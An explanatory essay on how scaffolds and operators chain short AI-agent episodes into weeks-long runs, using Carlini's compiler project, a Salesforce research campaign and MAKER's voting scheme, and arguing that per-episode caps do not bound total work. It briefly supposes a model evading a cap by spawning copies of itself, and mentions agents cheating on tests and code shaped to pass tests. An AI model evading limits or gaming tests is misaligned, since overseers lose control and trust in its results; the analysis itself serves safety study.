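# How scaffold builders and operators extend the horizon of AI agents, and what this means for per-episode limits

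## The claim, and the terms it depends on

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it open files, run programs, search the web and read the results. Most people use agents in short sittings, where they type a request and the model works for a few seconds or minutes, then stops and waits. The same model can also take part in work that lasts weeks. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions) over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Carlini had written a short script that started a new session each time the last one ended.

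A company that trains a model can limit how long any single run lasts, and that limit might also keep agents from taking on large, long and possibly dangerous projects. The objection is that long projects usually come from people who build and run software like Carlini's and string together runs that each stay within the limit. Whether the objection holds depends on several facts, and on how we define terms that engineers use loosely.

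### What makes up an agent

The smallest unit is the *model call*, which is one request to a language model and the output it returns. The *context window* is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account in one call. Engineers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software has to send everything the next call needs. Some windows now hold a million tokens. In *Long-running Agents*, a guide for software engineers, Osmani (2026) points out that even those fill up, and that output quality declines well before they do. Osmani adds that no window on any developer's roadmap would hold a 24-hour run.

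An *episode* is one bounded run of an agent, from a fresh start to a stop. It usually contains many model calls. After a call, the software carries out any requested action, such as running a test, and adds the result to the text of the next call. This continues until the model marks the job as finished, something breaks or the run reaches a limit. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, defines an episode as a complete attempt at a task, even if it spreads over several sessions. The compiler project could count as one episode under that definition, so a limit on episodes would have capped the whole project. Per-episode caps depend on the narrower definition, under which the project was nearly 2,000 episodes and a limit would have capped only each one separately.

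The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model. Chen and colleagues list its parts: the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the isolated environment where tools run, the storage for notes, the logic for retrying after an error, and the code for starting more agents. A *subagent* is another model run that an agent starts to do part of its task. *Chaining* means running many episodes, in sequence or in parallel, toward one goal. The *handoff* is the set of files or the summary that one episode uses to pass its state to the next.

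Any agent involves three roles. The *model developer* trains the model and offers access to it. The *scaffold builder* writes the software. The *operator* sets the agent to work, pays for it and decides whether it continues. Different parties often hold these roles. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has a scaffold that uses models from different developers for different jobs, and its customers send it their own tasks. Google rents out a platform for agents that run for days at a time. On a smaller scale, Osmani thinks an engineer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a task file. Sometimes one company holds all three roles. In the compiler project, Anthropic trained the model, made Claude Code (the scaffold inside Carlini's loop) and employed the researcher who ran it.

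### Two things called "horizon"

News about agents that "work for hours" tends to mix two quantities. *Run length* is how long an agent or a chain of episodes works, in clock time, steps or tokens. *Task horizon* is a measure of difficulty from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and security. The shortest took a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Among the longer ones was an eight-hour job of speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics processors. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. AI agents, each consisting of a model and a scaffold, then attempted the same tasks about eight times each. For every agent the researchers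 fitted a curve:

*p* = σ( β · (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task, and *t* is the time the task takes a human (the geometric mean of the successful human attempts). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the *50% task horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the agent completes with 50% probability. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. With a factor of five, the curve gives an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and, by symmetry, a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour task.

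The formula does not include how long the agent took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its measurements, states in its FAQ that the figure is not the length of time for which agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would write and revise. An agent may need only an hour or two to complete a task that takes a person eight hours. A note that METR (2026) published in January describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

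An agent with a short horizon can also have a long run length. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. An agent with a one-hour horizon could work through them for days. An agent that watches a server and restarts it after a crash can have a run length of months without meeting a problem that would hold up a technician for ten minutes.

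The terminology is confusing. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of steps it requires, which is neither what METR measures nor run length. They also call METR's measure "autonomy time", a name that suggests the interpretation METR rejects. Osmani more usefully distinguishes long-horizon reasoning from long-running execution. In his account, long-horizon reasoning depends mostly on model quality, and METR's figure tracks it. Long-running execution, in which a process lasts for hours or days and may call the model thousands of times, depends mostly on the harness.

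Even as a measure of difficulty, the task horizon is imprecise at the high end. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and estimated its horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. That estimate counts cheating (exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids) as failure. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raises it above 270 hours. METR regards neither number as robust. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. METR's November update, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom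 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That article summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, which also noted how often people had misread the original plot.

One detail of the method matters for any discussion of caps. METR's test runs have a token limit and a time limit, and its staff choose a scaffold for each model before the main test begins. So a published horizon describes a model in a particular scaffold under a particular per-episode cap. (METR has also studied how far the choice of scaffold moves the figure, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions.)

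### The caps in use

A per-episode cap limits the tokens, steps or time of a single episode. Four kinds are common.

| Cap | What it limits | Who usually sets it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Text that the model can take into account in one call | Model developer | Technical: longer inputs need more memory and computation |
| Output tokens | Text that the model may produce in one call or one run | Model developer sets a maximum, others may choose less | Technical and commercial |
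| Steps | Model calls or tool uses in one episode | Scaffold builder or operator | Commercial: an agent stuck in a loop costs money |
| Wall time | Clock time from start to stop | Scaffold builder, or whoever hosts the machines | Commercial and technical |

Unlike the other limits, the context window strictly applies to a single call. It ends an episode only if the scaffold can't make room for more text. Many scaffolds make room by summarising or discarding older text, at some risk to correctness. Operators often limit spending as well. Osmani warns that without a hard cap, an agent can spend a week's budget in an afternoon. METR limits its own test runs for measurement purposes.

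None of these caps was introduced to prevent harm, and operators can easily raise them by changing a setting to get more steps or paying for more tokens. A safety cap could limit the same quantities, but it would have to stop a run before it had gone far, even if the operator wanted to continue. It would also have to account for speed. If agents work several times faster than people, a one-hour cap allows several hours' worth of human work, and more with each faster model. When a third party wrote the scaffold, the model developer sees only a stream of model calls and has to infer where one episode ends and the next begins.

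### The argument

In these terms the objection to relying on per-episode caps has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents do work longer than one episode by chaining episodes.
2. People build the chains and keep them running.
3. Models seldom lengthen their own runs against a limit.
4. Therefore a per-episode cap does not bound what the whole system can do.

The claim depends mostly on premises 1 and 2. If an operator can start a new episode whenever the last one ends, and the handoff passes on enough context to continue the work, then the cap limits only the length of each episode, and the total amount of work depends on how many episodes the operator will pay for.

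However, the phrase "carries enough across" depends on the unstated assumption that a task can be split up. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion by pointing to tasks that can't be split. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. If the handoff loses that memory, a short cap may limit what the agent can do, however much the operator spends. The conclusion is only that the cap doesn't set a ceiling, so a cap may still make a project slower or more expensive.

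Premise 3 is different because it identifies what is wrong with the cap. If models often broke their limits, the obvious remedy would be stricter enforcement. If they seldom do, stricter enforcement would not fix the problem, because operators could still chain episodes even if no model ever broke the cap. If the premise is false, the cap has a second weakness, since models can get around it too. The premise is about frequency, so one incident would not refute it, though one incident could still do a great deal of damage.

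The claim that long runs come "from the scaffold" can mean two things: that the scaffold, rather than the model's ability, deserves the credit for a finished project, or that people made the run long, rather than a model evading its limits. The question of credit is hard to settle. Chen and colleagues report that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete, but they also list the division between model and harness among the field's open measurement problems. The compiler project is evidence against giving the scaffold all the credit. Carlini had tried the same project on earlier Claude models, and the previous one, Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

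The argument about caps does not depend on whether the model or the scaffold deserves the credit. Even if nearly all of the improvement came from the model, a person still wrote the loop and Anthropic still paid for the sessions, so premise 2 stands. Now suppose a model of modest ability reaches its limit and, without being told to, writes a script that keeps starting new copies of the model. The scaffold would deserve the credit for the long run, and the case would still count against premises 2 and 3 because no person had chosen to continue.

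## How a chain of short runs does long work

Programmers began running language models in loops almost as soon as the models were good enough to make it interesting. On 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that called the model repeatedly to pursue a goal the user typed in. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released a simpler program that became known as BabyAGI. Its loop took the first task off a list, sent it to the model, stored the result in an external database, had the model propose new tasks based on that result, and reordered the list. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that people were trying such programs on sales prospecting, podcast research and debugging. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate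 risk was accidentally running up a large bill from OpenAI. The programs tended to get stuck and repeat subtasks they had already tried. BabyAGI's first version didn't carry out the actions the model proposed, so it got no error messages or test failures to use in correcting its work. Today's chains use the same idea, but their models write far better code and have much larger context windows, and engineers have learned to add tests and crash recovery around the loop.

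### The parts of a chain

Each episode in a chain needs a trigger. In Carlini's compiler project, it was the end of the previous session. It can also be a clock or an outside event, such as an incoming message. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes agents that seem to run permanently but spend most of their time asleep, using no tokens. An event wakes the agent, which does one bounded run, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. The guide warns against letting every source of events call the agent directly, because two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. Instead, each source adds its events to a durable list, and a background process takes them from there. Some builders don't let the agent sleep. In Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), an open-source scaffold, the model keeps generating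 text in a loop even when no message has come in.

An agent starting a new episode also has to find out what to work on, and a task list tells it. In November 2025 Anthropic described a pattern in which a first agent turns a brief request, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack, into a set of files. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for programmers, the set includes a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository, a start-up script, and flags that record whether each feature passes its tests. (Git keeps every saved version of a set of files and merges changes from several contributors.) Anthropic's team chose JSON, a strict data format, for the feature list because the models were less likely to overwrite it. Later agents built one feature at a time.

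A task list shows what remains to be done but leaves out most of what the last episode learned, which belongs in the handoff. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work across summaries, uses a typical prompt that tells the model to write for "another agent that will resume the original task" and to cover progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue. The scaffold then starts the next context with only the original task prompt, this summary, and the last action with its result.

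Code, data and test logs are too bulky for a handoff, so they go into shared storage that every episode can open. A Git repository is the usual choice for software. Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, described in *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026), keeps a complete log of each session outside both the model and the scaffold. An agent can later fetch any part of that log, such as the events that led up to a mistake, even if they have left its context window.

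Each result also needs a check before the next episode builds on it, or an early error can spread through everything that follows. In software, the check is usually a test suite. Where no test exists, some builders use a separate model run as a reviewer. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran found that agents grading their own work confidently praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate reviewer was lenient too, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a reviewer sceptical than an agent critical of its own work.

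A chain that runs for days must be able to recover when a machine crashes or a connection drops. Anthropic first put the model's loop, the session log and the working files in a single container (an isolated environment on a server), and lost the whole session whenever the container failed. When the log is stored outside the container, a new copy of the scaffold can read it and continue from the last recorded event.

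Programmers have a more general technique for this, called *durable execution*. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, explains it with an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. The agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for delivery. The underlying software records the result of every step that touches the outside world. If the program crashes in the second week, it restarts from the beginning but uses the recorded results instead of repeating those steps. It returns to the state it was in before the crash without asking the manager again. Durable execution protects only against lost progress, so the agent still has to deal with changes in the outside world, such as a price the supplier may have raised during the wait.

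### Compaction and context resets

When a context window fills up, a scaffold can either compact the conversation or reset it. In *compaction*, the model summarises the earlier part of the conversation and the same agent carries on with the shorter history. In a *context reset*, the scaffold clears the window and starts a fresh agent, which has only the handoff and the files to work from. Compaction is simpler and keeps the conversation continuous. A reset uses more tokens and time, and it fails if the handoff leaves out something the new agent needs.

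Anthropic at first preferred resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, which engineers nicknamed "context anxiety". Resets fixed the problem, but compaction didn't, because it didn't give the agent a clean slate. The next model Rajasekaran used, Opus 4.5, largely stopped doing this, so he removed the resets and ran the whole build in one session with automatic compaction.

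The choice between compacting and resetting the context affects whether per-episode limits can stop a long run. A compacted session is still one episode, however many context windows of text it processes, so a limit on steps or clock time will eventually stop it. A reset ends one episode and begins another, so the count toward each limit restarts from zero.

Most coding agents compact their context as it fills up. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of their source code, found that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all have a model write a summary once the context passes a set number of tokens. OpenCode first deletes old tool outputs and summarises only if that isn't enough. Model developers have also begun to train models for compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows.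 The model compacts its session near the limit, continues in a fresh window and repeats this until the task is done. In OpenAI's internal tests, it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours.

Every compaction loses information, and the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what the session will need. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of compaction in a coding agent, calls a summary a prediction about those future needs. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Context Compaction Theory*. Suppose one person has read the whole history and may send a single message to a second person, who must then answer questions about the history using only that message. The length of the shortest message that keeps the error below a given level is the problem's one-way communication complexity. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest adequate summary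 has exactly this size, so no prompt or model can produce a smaller one that is still adequate.

They also tested a real system, Anthropic's compaction service. They put 15,000 items into its context, told it that they would later ask only whether a given item was on the list, and then did so. Its error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for this kind of question, did far better at the same size. A list of arbitrary items is about the hardest thing to summarise because it has no gist, so the result is weak evidence about how well a summary preserves the state of a software project. It does show that exact details should be kept in a file rather than in a summary.

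Losses also accumulate over a long session, because each compaction summarizes text that already includes the previous summary. Summarizing the full history each time would avoid this, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, reading 800,000 tokens of history would cost $8 and writing a 100,000-token summary another $5. The writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Standing instructions are at particular risk. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that across seven models, compaction raised violations of rules given earlier in a session from 0% to 30%.

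*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of managing context across four models and four window sizes. Most of the benefit came from preventing crashes when the window overflowed. Agents ran for longer but otherwise behaved much as before. Letting them recover deleted material, as Anthropic's session log does, did not improve accuracy, because the models rarely did so. However, the tasks came from standard benchmarks, and a log may be more useful in a project that lasts for weeks.

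In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) found that the timing of compaction determined whether an agent finished its task, though they ran each setup only once. Claude Opus 5.5 had to build a social network server with only 100,000 tokens of context, and Claude Code ends a session if the context fills up again right after compaction three times in a row.

### A compiler in two weeks

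Carlini's compiler project, which he described on 5 February 2026, used the simplest form of reset. A script ran one command in an endless loop. Each time, the command started Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off, gave it the same instruction file and saved the output to a log. The instructions told Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. Carlini remarks that Claude had no choice about continuing, since the loop would start another session anyway. The one exception came when an agent accidentally ran a command that killed every running shell, including the one running its own loop.

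Sixteen agents worked at once, each in a separate container with its own copy of a shared Git repository. To claim a task, such as handling "if" statements, an agent wrote a small text file named after the task into a folder of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the later claim and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its claim. The loop then opened a new session in a fresh container. Carlini used no supervising agent and gave the agents no other way to communicate. The agents usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious. When one got stuck on a bug, it often kept a running file of failed attempts, which a later session could read.

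Across the nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million to produce a 100,000-line compiler, at a cost of just under $20,000. The project was long, but its average session cost only about $10 and produced about 70,000 tokens. With 16 agents running day and night, the average session can't have lasted much longer than two and three-quarter hours.

Carlini wrote none of the compiler himself and spent most of his effort on the tests and tools around the agents. He collected high-quality test suites, wrote scripts that built existing open-source programs with the new compiler, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a system that ran the tests on every change and rejected changes that broke working code. To save space in the agents' context, the tests printed only a few lines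 and put the details in a log, with each error on a single line so that a text search would find it. Claude can't tell time and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise new failures, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests. Every session started with no context, so he had the agents keep extensive notes on the state of the project.

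This arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of independent failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, the agents moved on to separate open-source programs. They stopped making progress when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it in their own way and overwrote one another's fixes.

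Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, a mature compiler that he could trust to be correct. A new test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the fault down to particular files. Each agent then had its own files and bugs to work on. (Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took another technique.) In this case, the long task split into short ones only because an engineer found a way to split it, which the agents had not done, and his method relied on a correct compiler that already existed.

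The model mattered too. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5's still failed on large projects. Opus 4.6's compiler could build a version of Linux that starts up on three families of processors, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It still relies on GCC for the old 16-bit mode in which a PC processor starts, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed, because new work frequently broke old work. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus could do.

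Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and said it resembled a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He also noticed design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at general solutions, as one would expect from a chain whose only steady feedback was a test suite. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collected other doubts from programmers online. One pointed out how often a human engineer had to redesign the tests and rescue stuck agents. Another objected that the model had learned from the code it was asked to reproduce. Claude's lack of internet access during the work doesn't answer this objection, because compilers are among the best documented programs. These criticisms don't cast doubt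 on the chaining itself, but the compiler was a favourable case, with a precise specification, thousands of ready-made tests and a correct answer to compare against.

### A ten-day research campaign

A team at Salesforce AI Research tried chaining on a task with much slower feedback. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, derive their scaffold from a single premise:

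*C*, *P*, *A*, *F* ≪ *H*

*H* is the length of the work needed to reach the goal, in actions, tokens or clock time. It is a run length, not METR's measure of difficulty. ≪ means "far smaller than", and each of the four quantities on the left is the point at which something runs out.

| Quantity | What runs out | Example in a company | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* | The context window of one model call | A support ticket outlives the conversation that opened it | Gives the model short summaries in place of raw output |
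| *P* | The lifetime of one process or session | A job outlives its container | Keeps all state in files that a new session can read |
| *A* | The time until a person next looks in | A decision waits for a manager | Wakes the agent by a clock and reuses the person's earlier answers |
| *F* | The time until some component fails | A system breaks down halfway through | Detects the failure and restarts from the last saved state |

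When no person is there to deal with each of these, the scaffold has to. Nijkamp and colleagues add that the work may be too much for one process, that errors compound when nobody checks each step, and that money is limited. If the budget is *B* and the most capable model costs *c* per unit of work, that model alone can do at most *B*/*c* units. Giving routine work to cheaper models lets the same budget cover longer work.

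A clock wakes a supervising session, which the paper calls the driver. The driver reads the saved state, applies rules it fixed in advance, decides what to do, acts, and writes the new state to a checkpoint file. The scaffold blocks the session from ending until that file exists. Before stopping, the driver also records how long the clock should wait before the next wake-up. It may read at most forty lines of any log and delegates the rest.

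Worker sessions do most of the work. Each starts from a single file with the task, the goal, the constraints and what to return. The cheapest model likely to manage the task tries it first, and a more capable model reviews the result. If the first attempt fails, the worker tries again with feedback. If the second fails, the task moves up one level, with the human at the top.

The team asked the agent to reproduce a published finding about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by training on its own attempts at a task. To save time, engineers often let one group of machines generate attempts while another updates the model, so the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The finding was that training collapses when the attempts are too old, and that a statistical correction prevents the collapse. The agent had to show both effects in models of two sizes.

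It succeeded within ten days, eight of them under the clock's control. The driver woke 211 times, about once every 55 minutes, and lost its context 47 times, counting compactions, deliberate fresh starts and restarts after a failure. It used 438 worker sessions, 403 with routine models and 35 with stronger ones, and ran about 40 experiments. The campaign used 2,215 of the 3,000 GPU hours allowed for the whole project. A person attended once a day. The agent escalated 25 times, and the record also lists nine decisions that only the human was allowed to make.

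Several episodes from the campaign show what the scaffold contributed. Training the larger model on a single machine was too slow, at 958 seconds per step, and three worker sessions had ended without explaining why. The driver then wrote down six ranked hypotheses and sent a worker new directions every thirty minutes. The time per step fell to 180 seconds within one session. Separate reviewer sessions, which started with no knowledge of the conversation, produced seven critical findings in 30 reviews. One reviewer noticed that an agent could pass a planned test without solving the problem the test was supposed to measure.

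A smaller fault shows more clearly how software keeps such chains going when a model tends to stop early. A worker that was watching a running job ended its session too soon, and the machine sat idle until the driver next woke. The team's system added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The fix that lasted was a change to the scaffold, so that it would not end a worker's session while its job was still running.

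Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof rather than a benchmark, which seems right, since it was one run of one system on one task, reported by the people who built the system. They don't compare it with the same models in a simpler scaffold, so the campaign can't establish their stronger claim that the ability to work this long lies in the harness rather than the model. The task also had a known answer, which makes success easier to recognise than in original research, and the agent's independence was limited, with 25 escalations in ten days. The campaign adds to the compiler example a case in which a single experiment could run for hours, no ready-made test suite existed, and much of the work was deciding what to try next.

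### Where the continuity lies

Each session in both projects was short compared with the whole project. In the compiler project every session began with an empty context, and the Salesforce driver lost its context about once every four or five wake-ups. Only a set of files and a program that started the next session lasted, and that program needn't contain a model. Carlini could have stopped all 16 agents at any moment, lost a few hours of unmerged work and started again the next day, but deleting the repository would have ended the project.

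Because the continuity lies outside the model, builders can also add it to agents they did not write. In *Harness-of-Harness*, Hu (2026) put an outer loop of planning, coding and testing around three existing coding agents, each with a model from a different company. In a run of several days, more than 70 rounds of this loop produced a playable first-person shooter with a storyline and sound. The coding agents only had to finish one round and leave files that the next round could use, so they did not need to be able to run for days.

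Some models, such as GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, are trained for compaction, so writing a good handoff summary is now partly a skill of the model. But software still has to store the summary and send it back, and the work continues only as long as that software keeps calling the model.

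## When chaining works and when it fails

In the compiler project, a test suite caught mistakes between sessions, and in the Salesforce campaign, reviewers and repeated attempts did. Without such checks, the chance of success falls with every added step. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and nobody repairs errors, a task of *s* steps succeeds with probability *p*ˢ. At 99.9% per step, an agent gets through 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and through 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

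That formula doesn't include the number of episodes. An operator who starts a fresh episode every hundred steps gets the same result as one who runs a single episode to the end, unless restarting changes *p* or gives somebody a chance to find and fix an error. Premise 1 therefore depends on how well a chain can catch errors between episodes, and on whether a fresh start makes the next steps easier or harder.

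The formula is too pessimistic for most real projects. Carlini's agents wrote plenty of bugs, but later sessions fixed many of them. The formula fits work in which a single unnoticed error ruins every later step.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task of that unforgiving kind, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution handled five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

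The team's system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting positions, and the software copies both into the next prompt.

MAKER repeats each request until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discards any answer that is too long or breaks the required format, and asks again instead of trying to repair it. A simple question shouldn't need a long answer, so length is a sign of confusion. In one sample, the model tried to move a disk that lay under another, found three legal moves when it had been told to expect one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

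To work out how often voting picks the right move, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong answer is the same wrong answer. (Wrong answers that differ would split their votes.) If a call is right with probability *p*, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The reason is a symmetry. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer *k* ahead gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped sequence. Every winning sequence has such a counterpart, so the same ratio holds between the overall chances of winning and losing.

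With *p* = 0.99 and a million moves, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong moves expected in a million | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 102 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

The required lead *k* grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. A chain of a billion moves at the same error rate would need *k* = 6 for a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Longer calls, however, would make the scheme impractical. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and by the team's cost formula the whole job would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

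Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model not specially trained to reason, erred on 0.22% of moves. The reasoning model o3-mini was barely better at 0.18%, and a small Llama model failed every time. At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, a chain without voting would make about 2,300 wrong moves. The team calculated that if each move needed a lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini would have at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. The projected cost was $3,500, compared with $9,400 for o3-mini.

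They ran the whole puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini and a limit of 750 output tokens per call. The first vote on each move used a temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words) of 0, and the others used 0.1. With at least three calls per move, the run took over three million calls, and every move was correct.

For this kind of task, premise 1 has very strong support. The chain passed its state along more than a million times, and no per-episode cap loose enough for ordinary use would have affected it.

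### What voting depends on

MAKER worked under conditions that most long projects don't meet. One was that people had already done the planning. Every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A programmer could turn this into a few lines of ordinary code. Meyerson and colleagues accept this. They wanted to know whether models can carry out a plan over a great many steps, which they treated as a separate question from whether models can come up with one. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, also describes the result as the execution of a known plan.

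In a smaller experiment, the agents also split up the task themselves. Some proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a start, but multiplication can be split up by a standard method taught in school, and no such method exists for designing a compiler.

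Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by four votes lowers the chance of success to 16%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

The formula also assumes that votes are independent. In the full run, step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the competing wrong answers, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. These answers agreed on the move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so their votes were counted separately. The team had checked for shared errors beforehand and found that two runs over 10,000 sample moves never went wrong on the same move. But each run contained only about 22 errors, so the test rules out strong correlation and could easily miss a rare move that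 the model tends to get wrong. In the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a later voting system, states the same assumptions outright and justifies independence by the use of different random seeds. Evidence from harder questions points the other way. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, puts the effective number of votes at

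*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of attempts and ρ the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. Telling different voters to use different strategies did not solve the problem.

Mixing models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 answered correctly.

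A compiler test suite avoids this problem because it checks the work without relying on the model's judgment. If a project has no such test and the model tends to make the same error, adding votes only makes the chain repeat that error more consistently.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Work is easy to chain when its episodes don't depend on each other. Examples are a thousand separate mathematics problems, which METR doesn't count as one long task, and a search for a few facts in ten million words. An operator can continue such work for as long as the money lasts.

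Towers of Hanoi shows that a chain can do more than that. Every move depends on the position left by the one before it, but the steps still divide well into separate calls, because each call needs only the current position of the 20 disks and the previous move.

A chain therefore needs a state that is complete and short enough to write down. Debugging, METR's example of a task that resists splitting, often has no such state. Suppose an agent is looking for the fault that makes a shop's server lose one order in ten thousand. By noon it has tried four fixes. The repository holds the current code but doesn't record why four plausible explanations were wrong. The agent can put those reasons in its handoff, but it can't yet tell which odd line in a log will explain a failure that appears at four o'clock. If the handoff omits that line, the agent in the next episode has to find it again, or wastes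 time on a fix that has already failed.

Chaining could still work here, because a long enough running file of failed attempts, like the ones Carlini's agents kept, might hold everything that matters.

A task can also become divisible. The Linux kernel bug held up all of Carlini's agents until he built a test that assigned faults to particular files, which let the agents divide the work.

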